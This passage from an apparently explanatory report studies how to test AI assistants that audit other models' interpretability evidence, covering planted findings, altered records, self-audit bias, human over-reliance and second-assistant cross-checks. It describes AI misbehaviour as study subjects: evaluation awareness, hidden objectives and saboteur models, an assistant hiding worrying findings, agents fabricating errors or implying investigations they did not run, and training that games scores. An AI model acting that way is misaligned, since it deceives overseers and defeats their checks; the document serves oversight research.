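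Related models can still produce useful criticism. Mythos Preview reviewed a nearly finished draft of the Opus 4.8 system card, with access to Anthropic's internal discussions. It judged the assessment mostly accurate but noted, among other gaps, that no evaluation tested whether the model behaved well in training just to influence how training changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section for Claude's review of the risk assessment. However, a favourable review from a related model is less reassuring than one from an unrelated reviewer.

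The argument for accepting these risks has also become weaker since Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 4.8 as "very low", but rated the later Claude Mythos 5.2 one step worse, as "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the newer rating. A developer that is less confident that its models have no dangerous goals has less justification for using them as auditors.

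The Mythos 5.2 system card also contains results from an audit in which an assistant read interpretability evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

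In cheema's view, the card doesn't make clear how common evaluation awareness is and says little about how it changes the model's behaviour. The second criticism matters especially here, because descriptions of activations can't show that awareness affected a choice without an intervention. If the investigator and judge were themselves Claude models, they might share assumptions about what counts as a sign of awareness. The rise from 32% to 43% could still reflect a real change in the models, but the percentages would then depend on how one Claude model interprets another's internals.

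## How to test whether an assistant reports faithfully

A tester can measure how well an assistant reports by giving it evidence with known contents, whether or not the assistant is related to the target. Coverage, support, evidence dependence and lean each need a different test, and a self-audit needs a test that varies what the assistant knows about the target's identity.

### Planted findings

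A *planted finding* is a known piece of evidence that a tester puts into the record to see whether the assistant reports it. The tester can train a behaviour into the target and run the tools on it, as in AuditBench, or write the finding directly into the tools' output. For example, the tester might edit one of 200 genuine feature records to show a feature labelled "hides reasoning from the user" as strongly active at the start of an answer. If the report omits this finding, the assistant must have missed it, because the evidence was in the record, whereas a trained behaviour may be missing from the report because the tools didn't detect it. The score is coverage, the share of planted findings that appear in the report.

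*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a careful test of this kind. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke, made 24 copies with one flaw each, and mixed them with the eight originals. The flaw was a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using only the model's predictions. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before any run, had a program apply them, and checked the log for attempts to look inside the tool that hid the flaws. Astra found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models and almost always listed it first.

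Astra also reported many other problems. It listed at least one in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and across all runs 60% of the 1,089 checkable reports failed the check that Liu and Yang had set. Most of these described something real but smaller than the threshold, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that a follow-up analysis could not find in the model. A coverage score does not penalize reports that fail the check, so an assistant that copied all 200 records into its report would score perfectly.

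Testers therefore also need files without planted defects, and someone has to check what those files contain. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports recall alongside false positives and precision for this reason. Its first answer key listed one defect in cases that contained two, so AI auditors were penalised for correct findings. The prompts had also stated that there was exactly one defect, which auditors would not be told in a real audit.

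Testers can learn more by scoring the assistant's working log separately from its report. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught only 27% of the errors researchers had inserted into scientific papers. Some of its misses were errors it had noted in its log but left out of the final review.

### Claims checked against the records

The tester measures support by asking the assistant to attach a record number to every claim, then comparing each claim with its record. A program can check numbers, layers, token positions and exact labels. To check "patching at layer 20 had no effect at the line break", it would look for a record with that layer and position and an effect below a set size. A person or a judge model has to assess a claim such as "the model is hiding its motive", and checking a claim about causes may require a new intervention on the target model.

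Programs are worth using wherever they can do the checking, though they can check only what someone has managed to write as a rule. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares a checking program with language-model judges on the same evidence, which contained 553 deliberate faults. The program caught all of them, one judge caught 61.8%, and a judge with a calculator caught 57.7%. The judge with the calculator had the lower total because it didn't finish some cases that the other judge did. In the cases both finished, which contained 484 faults, it caught slightly more (318 against 307).

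Judges also do better when they can rerun the work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. On 30 projects, it agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% when it could not run the code or could read only the final report. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, plus 51 they had missed. In one project, the report gave a score of 0.66 but the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent that did the original work had used only some of the examples. Only one expert, who was also an author of the paper, reviewed each project, so the experts' judgments are an uncertain standard.

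When a claim fails, the tester should record whether the effect it describes is absent from the evidence or present but trivial. Astra's 60% failure rate combined the two, and an auditor would respond differently to an invented effect than to a long list of negligible ones.

### Altered evidence

To measure evidence dependence, the tester compares the assistant's reports on intact and altered evidence. Three alterations are useful:

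- **Deletion.** The tester removes every record of a finding. The assistant should stop reporting it.
- **Shuffling.** The tester substitutes records from another target. The assistant should report what the new records show or, if it has a transcript to compare them with, point out that they don't fit. Yoo's assistant rarely did so when it received evidence from the wrong passage.
- **Reversal.** The tester turns a result around, for example by changing "steering made the model more deceptive" to "less deceptive". The assistant's claim should turn around too.

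Reversing the evidence is especially useful when the assistant might know or guess the answer, because an assistant relying on memory would then give the opposite report from one relying on the evidence. If testers delete the evidence instead, an assistant that remembers the finding might stop reporting it only because it has nothing to cite.

The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as success. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that agents often pass on altered information without noticing. This is the right behaviour when testing whether the assistant's reports follow its records. When testing whether the assistant notices corrupted records, it is a failure only if the assistant had another source that could have revealed the corruption.

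A useful control is to run the assistant without any internal evidence. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published case studies in which NLAs had helped researchers explain a behaviour, including one in which Claude answered English questions in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLAs may still have helped the researchers, but a report that named the right cause would not have shown that its author needed an NLA to find it.

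### Matched pairs and changed names

To test whether an assistant leans toward worrying or reassuring findings, the tester needs pairs of findings that differ only in that respect. Both should come from the same tool, layer and position, with the same strength. In one record, amplifying a feature might make the target admit its mistakes less often, and in the other, more often. The tester gives the assistant the two versions in separate runs, in otherwise identical files. Zahraei and colleagues built their FaithGap test on the same principle. The tester should score wording as well as inclusion, because an assistant could report both findings but soften only the worrying one.

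For a self-audit, the tester presents the same records as coming from the assistant's own model, from another developer's model, or from a model with no name. Any consistent difference is an effect of the label. But an assistant may also recognise a relative's style or share its blind spots when there is no label. To measure this, the tester has two assistants, A and B, each audit both models with the names removed:

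own-model penalty = ½[(C_AB − C_AA) + (C_BA − C_BB)]

C_AB is A's coverage when it audits B. Suppose A's coverage is 0.70 on itself and 0.80 on B, while B's is 0.74 on itself and 0.82 on A. The penalty is ½(0.10 + 0.08) = 0.09. Averaging the two differences cancels out any gap in general ability between the assistants or in difficulty between the targets.

If auditors plan to have the target interpret its own records in the original conversation, they should also test it in that format, because Khullar and colleagues found that the format can matter much more than the label.

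### A small test plan

The following plan covers all five tests in 240 runs. Its results are invented. A tester takes 60 files of 200 records each from models that people have already examined closely, and makes four versions of each file:

1. The original file.
2. The file with one worrying finding planted in it. Across the 60 files, 20 of these findings are subtle, 20 clear and 20 blatant.
3. The file with the matching reassuring finding instead.
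4. The second version again, but with the assistant's own model named as the target.

Before any run, the tester writes down what counts as reporting a finding, such as naming the behaviour and citing the planted record. The assistant then reports once on each version, in a new conversation each time.

| What the tester counts | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted worrying findings in the report | 51 of 60 | Coverage 0.85 |
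| Same claim made from the original file | 4 of 60 | Dependence 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78 |
| Original files with a serious false claim | 9 of 60 | False-alarm rate 0.15 |
| Sampled claims that their records bear out | 88 of 100 | Support 0.88 |
| Matching reassuring findings in the report | 55 of 60 | Lean 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07 |
| Worrying findings reported under the assistant's own name | 49 of 60 | Change of −0.03 |

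The lean of 0.07 is weak evidence of bias. Suppose the assistant reported only the reassuring version in seven pairs and only the worrying version in three, and treated both versions alike in the other 50. An unbiased assistant would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. The name effect is even smaller.

Suppose the assistant reported all 20 blatant findings, 19 of the 20 clear ones and 12 of the 20 subtle ones. Its overall coverage is 85%, but its coverage of subtle findings is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. An auditor looking for a well-concealed goal should use the figure for subtle findings.

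### What sixty successes would prove

Suppose instead that the assistant had reported all 60 planted findings. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an assistant reports all 60 planted findings, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of planted findings, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 planted findings without a miss. A single miss in 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%.

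The trials also have to be independent. In Liu and Yang's test, the three runs on each model always agreed, so the repeats added no information about how often Astra misses a flaw. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between them. With r = 3 and ρ = 1, the 72 runs count as 24, and the 95% interval around the 96% success rate is 80% to 99%. If a tester's 60 trials were 20 findings shown three times each with identical outcomes, the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score would be 14% instead of 5%.

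More importantly, the formula assumes that the planted findings are a random sample of the findings the auditor cares about, but testers plant only the kinds they think of. Suppose 80% of the important findings in real audits resemble the planted ones, and the assistant misses 5% of these and 60% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 16%. Planting another thousand findings of the familiar kind would still give an estimate of about 5%.

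An AI reviewer's success at catching errors can vary widely with the kind of error, the research field and the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 30 recent research papers at three levels of severity. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. In astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 79.5% of numerical errors but only 18.2% of misrepresented citations. In machine-learning papers, it caught more than half of the misrepresented citations, apparently because it knew that literature better. When both models were given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of all errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%, so one assistant's score is a poor guide to another's.

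The amount of material also matters. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents and asked a model to find them. The model found 50% in single documents but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also invented errors in the style of the planted ones, such as a "telepathic squirrel". It found absurd insertions more easily than reversed meanings. A test with 20 records and a conspicuous planted feature would therefore probably overstate how well an assistant handles 2,000 records and a subtle one.

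Liu and Yang's 96% has similar limits. The one flaw Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the test doesn't show what Astra would have found without that list.

### Agents that explain circuits

A tester can give an assistant a problem that researchers have already solved, instead of planting anything. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues did this with six published analyses of circuits. The circuits consist mostly of attention heads, components that move information between tokens. In the best-known task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two of the six analyses cover this task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small model. The others cover acronyms, comparisons of years, the colours of objects,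 and which object is in which box.

They compared two systems, both running on Claude Opus 4.1. The agentic system examined one component at a time. It chose experiments from a set of tools that included attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. After reading the results, it proposed several hypotheses and ran more experiments until it settled on an explanation, making an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. The one-shot system received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Opus then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

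Both systems scored fairly well, though neither consistently matched the human experts, and the agentic system did no better overall than the one-shot system. But the scores did not reflect whether a system had tested its explanation, so a tested explanation would score the same as an identical untested one. For one attention head, the agent wrote new sentences about companies instead of people to see whether the head responded to grammar or specifically to people. The one-shot system could not run such tests.

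The published answers were not always reliable either. Besides the "previous-token" head that often attended elsewhere, Haklay and colleagues checked a large group of heads that supposedly retrieve the right object in the box task. Some of them did not consistently behave as described over 500 examples.

The models may also have known the answers. Opus recited the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, and GPT-5, the judge, could recite it too, though less completely. This was easy to overlook because most of the explanations avoided the published terminology and neither system reproduced the published account perfectly. An imperfect score therefore doesn't prove that a model is working from evidence. On the box task, Opus said it did not recognise the circuit but guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example.

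To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues ran the scrambling test described earlier on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, three times at each of seven scrambling levels. Both systems' performance stayed steady up to 70% scrambling and fell sharply beyond it, so the one-shot system also relied at least partly on its evidence.

The flat stretch below 70% could mean that the assistant filled the gaps from memory or that the pattern was still visible. For example, suppose a head gives the right name a probability of 0.9 on every prompt, and scrambling moves that 0.9 to a random word. At 60% scrambling, the right name keeps 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a wrong word gets 0.54. The wrong word is more likely on any single prompt, but over ten prompts it keeps changing while the right name always has at least 0.36, so a careful reader could still work out the head's role. The experiment can't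 distinguish between these explanations. Reversed results could, if they consistently pointed to a different role, and so could applying the same scrambling to an unpublished circuit.

### Scoring without a published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that decide where each head looks, then separately the weights that decide what it writes, and average the two changes in the output to get a distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The *silhouette score* measures this. For each head it is

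s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The scores run from −1 to 1. The table shows averages for the five tasks they tested.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agentic system | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
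| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping, but their scores are close to zero, and even the experts' scores are modest. Groupings with higher scores also agreed more with the experts' groups on four of the five tasks, but there was almost no relationship on Pythia. The swap test measures only the grouping, so a system could put the right heads together and describe their job wrongly without lowering its score. The test therefore can't replace checking the descriptions in a report.

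Circuits that researchers build themselves better address the problem of memory. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers derived from short programs that specify each component's true role. Their best agent described the overall task correctly 83% of the time, but individual components were harder to describe.

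They also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of these tasks. It described the task correctly as often as their own agent running on the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it inferred the task from examples without loading the network. An auditor reading those four reports would have had good reason to think they came from examining the internals, but could have learned from the tool log that they did not.

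### Testing explanations on the model itself

An assistant can also test its own claims on the target before reporting them. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, propose a method for this called FAX (XAI stands for explainable AI). The assistant first drafts an explanation using ordinary tools, some of which are unreliable. It splits the draft into claims, notes where each one came from, and plans up to three tests for each doubtful claim. Every test changes the target's input and runs the target again. For example, if the draft says that a game-playing model made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the assistant can remove the iron from the scene. If the model still makes the pickaxe, the test counts against the claim. In the final explanation, the assistant keeps the claims that survive, rewrites or drops the refuted ones, and marks or omits the unclear ones.

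The authors tested FAX on models trained to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. One model sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided fighting, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain their choices. In 41 scenarios, a user asked a question such as why the model was collecting wood. To score an explanation, a judge model used it to make five predictions, each about what the game-playing model would do after a specific change to the scene. A program then made each change and ran the game-playing model, and the score was the share of predictions that were correct.

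| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, general knowledge only | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Tools and a draft, without checks | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Draft, then general reflection on it | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Raw tool output, no language model | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Asking the assistant to reflect on its draft did not help, although it produced a rewritten explanation, as FAX did. When both methods started from the same drafts, FAX beat reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Judge models rated the unchecked explanations as being as informative, relevant and fluent as the checked ones, or nearly so, which means a reader could not have told from the prose which explanations would predict the model's behaviour.

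Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions failed. A prediction can also fail because the judge derived it badly, so the score doesn't measure the share of true statements in an explanation. With a smaller judge, FAX's score fell to 0.28, though it still ranked first. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may also lead to easier predictions than one that describes a broad strategy. The experiment didn't include an assistant that got the same number of extra queries without aiming them at specific claims, and it had no human participants.

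The same study shows that general knowledge can be mistaken for faithfulness. On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, an assistant with no tools scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for chance. The assistant probably knew that high glucose suggests diabetes, and the model it was explaining had learned the same thing. A tester should therefore use targets whose behaviour differs from what an informed outsider would expect.

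None of these targets was a language model, and the explanations were about behaviour rather than activations. The equivalent check in an audit would be to test each important claim with a prompt edit, a patching experiment or a steering experiment. This would take more compute. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same process without checks.

### Objections to the tests

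An assistant may recognise a planted finding and report it only because it suspects a test. Karvonen and colleagues point out that when narrow training plants a behaviour, the tools often show a concept that is missing from the prompt, which doesn't happen with naturally occurring behaviours. The best safeguard is to add realistic planted findings to live audits at random and keep the list sealed until the report is finished. If a separate model can't tell the planted records from the real ones, the assistant probably can't either. An assistant that deliberately hid 10% of worrying findings would then report all 30 of 30 planted ones only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The tester has to remove the planted findings before anyone acts on the report.

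A judge model may share the assistant's errors. If both treat a feature about reward models as trivial, the judge won't mark down a report for omitting it. Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from three companies, which were unanimous in the first round 93.5% of the time, but models trained on similar text can agree on a mistake. Khan and colleagues took the lower of two judges' scores and compared the result with human ratings, which reduces undeserved credit more directly. Testers can avoid much of the problem by planting findings, because a program can search the report for the planted record's number. Where a judge model is unavoidable, people should regrade a sample of reports that includes some the judge passed.

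An assistant trained to score well on a test may learn to raise its score without reporting more faithfully. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict what the target would do but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong. Training on a narrower task worked better. Models that learned to say whether a given prompt edit would change their behaviour also improved in a setting that the training had not covered. Training on a score can therefore teach something useful, and the tester can check whether it has by keeping some kinds of planted finding out of training. If coverage rises only for the kinds used in training, the assistant has learned to do well on the test and not to report faithfully in general.

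The hardest objection is that nobody knows the right answer in a real audit. Auditors use interpretability tools to investigate, for example, whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues reply that testers should use questions of the same form whose answers they can obtain. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. An explanation of the error should let a reader predict that change.

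Their argument is stronger when an assistant fails the test than when it passes. An assistant that can't explain causes that are easy to check is unlikely to do better with hidden ones, but one that passes may still fail on hidden causes because the tools may not supply the right kind of evidence. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the relevant cause appeared explicitly in the NLA descriptions for only 0.6% of the prompt edits that changed the model's behaviour. The assistant had to infer the cause for the rest, and it would have to do the same in a real audit, where nobody could check its inference by running the edit.

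## How auditors rely on the report, and which cross-checks help

Even an assistant that tests well will sometimes invent a claim or omit a finding, and the auditor then has to notice the mistake. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*. The two main experiments on over-reliance described here tested members of the public on everyday material, not professional auditors on interpretability evidence, but they show how people respond when a wrong conclusion comes with a good explanation.

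### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to assess ten loan applications each. Participants first judged whether each applicant was creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income and credit history. They then saw an AI system's prediction, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer.

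One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations of it, such as a ranking of the facts that influenced it most. They did this through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that kept returning to the facts the participants themselves had relied on, or an open-ended conversation with an agent running on GPT-4.

| Explanation | Kept own answer when it was right and the AI wrong | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
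|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group did better than the AI system alone. People who talked to the language-model agent spent the most time on the task but were the worst at naming the facts that had influenced the predictions.

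He and colleagues suspect that an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do, contributes to over-reliance. Participants who felt they understood the system well, or trusted it more, tended to over-rely on it. This fits their explanation, but it is a correlation, so the feeling of understanding may not have caused the over-reliance.

Fluent conversation may have made the problem worse, though the evidence is weak. The language-model group kept significantly fewer correct answers than the dashboard group, but its difference from the scripted-chat group was not significant. The researchers also added the language-model group after preregistering the rest of the study. Each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, so individual rates were noisy.

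Auditors may over-rely on the assistant's report even if they form an opinion before reading it. Every participant in this experiment formed an opinion first, and those who received explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

### Explanations that help people check

Explanations can also improve judgement. When the AI was right, people using the scripted chat corrected 60% of their own mistakes, compared with 35% without explanations. No other interface significantly improved this rate. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations kept people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if the explanations made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

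Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three aids for checking an AI system's answers. They gave 162 people answers that the system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the correct answers with plausible errors. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. The model had been told to justify the answer, but participants were told that it was checking the answer.

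The published averages are enough to work out roughly how many errors each group caught. If a is the share of answers people accepted and c the share they judged correctly, then with 30% of answers wrong,

share of wrong answers caught = (c − a + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Aid | Time per judgement | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
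| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

People with the explanation caught about half as many errors as the other groups. Overall accuracy can miss this difference, because accepting nearly everything scores well when most answers are right. If the same rates applied to a report in which 90% of the claims were true, readers with explanations would judge about 92% of the claims correctly, compared with about 89% for readers with the full source. But the readers with explanations would accept 60% of the false claims. An organisation that evaluated its auditors by overall accuracy would therefore choose explanations, even though they are the worse aid for catching errors.

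Participants did not trust the explanations more than the article or the paragraphs. But they rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at an average of 5.4 out of 7 when they had explanations, compared with 4.1 when they had the article. An auditor who is sceptical of an assistant's explanations may therefore still end up too confident in its findings.

The explanations did the most harm when answers combined several pieces of information, such as a study's main finding. A claim that a model conceals its motives is more like these answers than like a study's location. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals who care about the data may be less likely to accept a language model's explanations, but they did not test this. They also suggest trying explanations that argue both for and against a claim, which earlier studies found may reduce over-reliance but not eliminate it.

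### People who investigate for themselves

Anthropic has tested human auditors with an *auditing game*, in which one group of researchers trains a hidden objective into a model and others try to discover it. Marks and colleagues introduced the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

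People can therefore uncover a concealed objective by working through the evidence themselves, at least when it includes the training data. The comparison doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, because the successful team had both. When Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, both interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to success. In one run, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

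These results don't establish that people are better auditors than agents, because each human team can play only once. Agents did have some difficulties that people wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation.

Human auditors can also work alongside an agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditing agent correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage Anthropic from two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so success on these five models is encouraging but provides little evidence that the approach would catch a model with a well-concealed goal.

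### Linking every claim to the raw record

An auditor can require the assistant to link each claim to the record behind it, so that the auditor doesn't have to search for the record. The link should lead to the tool's own output, with the layer, token position and surrounding text. If it leads to the assistant's description of that output, the auditor just has another explanation to trust. An SAE feature's label is already an interpretation, so the auditor also needs the text snippets that activate the feature.

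The experiment by Irons and colleagues gives the best evidence for this check. People who saw original paragraphs caught about twice as many errors as people who saw an explanation, and spent only about eight seconds more on each judgement. An ordinary word-matching program had selected the paragraphs. This suggests that a program should also choose the context an auditor sees around a cited record, so that the assistant can't leave out an inconvenient caveat.

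An auditor working at the speed of the group with the whole article would take about 15 minutes to check a report of 20 claims. Patching results would take longer to check, and some claims would need a new experiment. The links also help only if auditors follow them. In the chatbot study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation in fewer than a tenth of the answers that had one, so assigning auditors particular claims to check is safer than leaving the choice to them.

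Links can expose unsupported claims but not omissions. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people worked faster from excerpts than from full texts but missed more of the key information. An auditor who checks only the cited records could also miss key information.

### Reading records the assistant did not cite

To look for omissions, an auditor can read a random sample of the records that the report leaves out. Take the earlier example of 200 records, five of them important. Suppose the report cites 20 records, including two of the important ones. The other three are among the 180 uncited records. If the auditor reads 30 of these at random, the chance of seeing at least one important record is

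1 − (150/180 × 149/179 × 148/178) = 42%

Reading 60 records raises this chance to 71%. With 2,000 records and still only three important omissions, reading 60 would give a chance of only about 9%. Random inspection is therefore a poor way to find rare evidence in a large audit. It works better for detecting an assistant's habits, such as regularly ignoring steering results, because many of the sampled records would show the problem.

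The auditor is more likely to find important evidence by sampling more heavily where it is likely to be. In the Haiku audit, for example, the revealing descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the target's reply. Some of the sample should still be random, in case the important evidence is somewhere else.

An auditor may see an important record without recognising that it matters. Auditors who know that the assistant did not cite a record may assume it is trivial, so it helps to mix cited and uncited records and hide which are which. The calculation above assumes that auditors always recognise important records, but none of the studies described here measured how well people do this with interpretability records.

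### A fixed search

In a fixed search, the auditor writes a set of queries before the investigation, and a program runs all of them. The search might list every feature whose label mentions deception, testing or concealment, together with the strongest features at the start of each reply. The results go directly to the auditor. The assistant can read them, but it can't change the queries or delete results. This requires running the program on a separate copy of the records that the assistant can't edit.

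AuditBench gives some indirect support for this approach, because a batch tool reliably revealed some behaviours that agents rarely found when they ran the prompts themselves. Discretion makes agents flexible, but in these cases it also led them to miss behaviours.

Poorly chosen queries can make an audit worse, as the ready-made transcripts did on average in the same benchmark. A fixed search also misses evidence phrased in unexpected words. In the prompt-editing tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a word search would almost never have found the relevant cause, because it rarely appeared in the NLA descriptions.

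Running the search takes little effort, but someone has to read the results. A search for a word such as "deception" will also match features that respond to novels or news about fraud. Running the same queries on models already examined closely would show how many matches to expect from a sound model. The auditor could then concentrate on what is unusual about the target instead of reading every match.

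### A second assistant from another developer

An auditor can also give the same records to a second assistant and compare the two reports. How much this helps depends on whether the assistants miss the same findings. If each misses a share m of the findings and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose two assistants each miss 20% of the findings. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 0.2² = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. The second assistant then catches only 40% of what the first one missed, compared with 80% with independent misses.

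Correlated misses can also make the search look complete. Suppose there are 50 important findings and two assistants each report 40. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both would report the same 36 findings, and together they would report 44 different ones. An auditor who assumed independence could estimate the total from the overlap as 40 × 40 ÷ 36, or about 44, and conclude that nothing was missing, even though both reports would omit six findings.

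Language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

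Choosing a different developer helped only modestly. In the first collection, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In the second, the difference was 6.6 points after they also accounted for features such as architecture and size. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. The two best assistants available may therefore share more errors than an auditor would expect from models with different developers.

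*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. If misses in an audit had a correlation of 0.77, the average for the three pairs, both assistants would miss about 16% of the findings, and the second would add very little.

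None of these studies measured omissions, so their figures can't simply replace ρ in the formula. Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can agree or disagree, but when both assistants omit a finding, there are no answers to compare. Auditors can measure the correlation between two assistants' omissions by giving both the same planted findings. If each misses 12 of 60, they would share two or three misses on average if their omissions were independent, and about seven if the correlation were 0.5.

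Combining runs of even a single system can help. When Anthropic ran many copies of its investigator agent in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate in the auditing game rose from 13% to 42%. This suggests that many single runs failed by chance, such as by settling on a wrong hypothesis early, rather than because of a blind spot shared by every run. But Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so the figures may not hold for other models.

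Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and ten would include one 75% of the time. The combined system therefore did worse than a perfect judge choosing from many independent runs would have done. The runs may have shared some errors, or the combining process may have overlooked or rejected some correct answers.

A second assistant roughly doubles the cost of the AI analysis and adds its own false alarms. If each assistant raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models and the errors are independent, at least one will raise a false alarm on almost 10% of them. The auditor can make good use of disagreement by spending most of the reading time on findings that appear in only one report, but this won't reveal findings that neither assistant reported.

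### What developers give outside auditors

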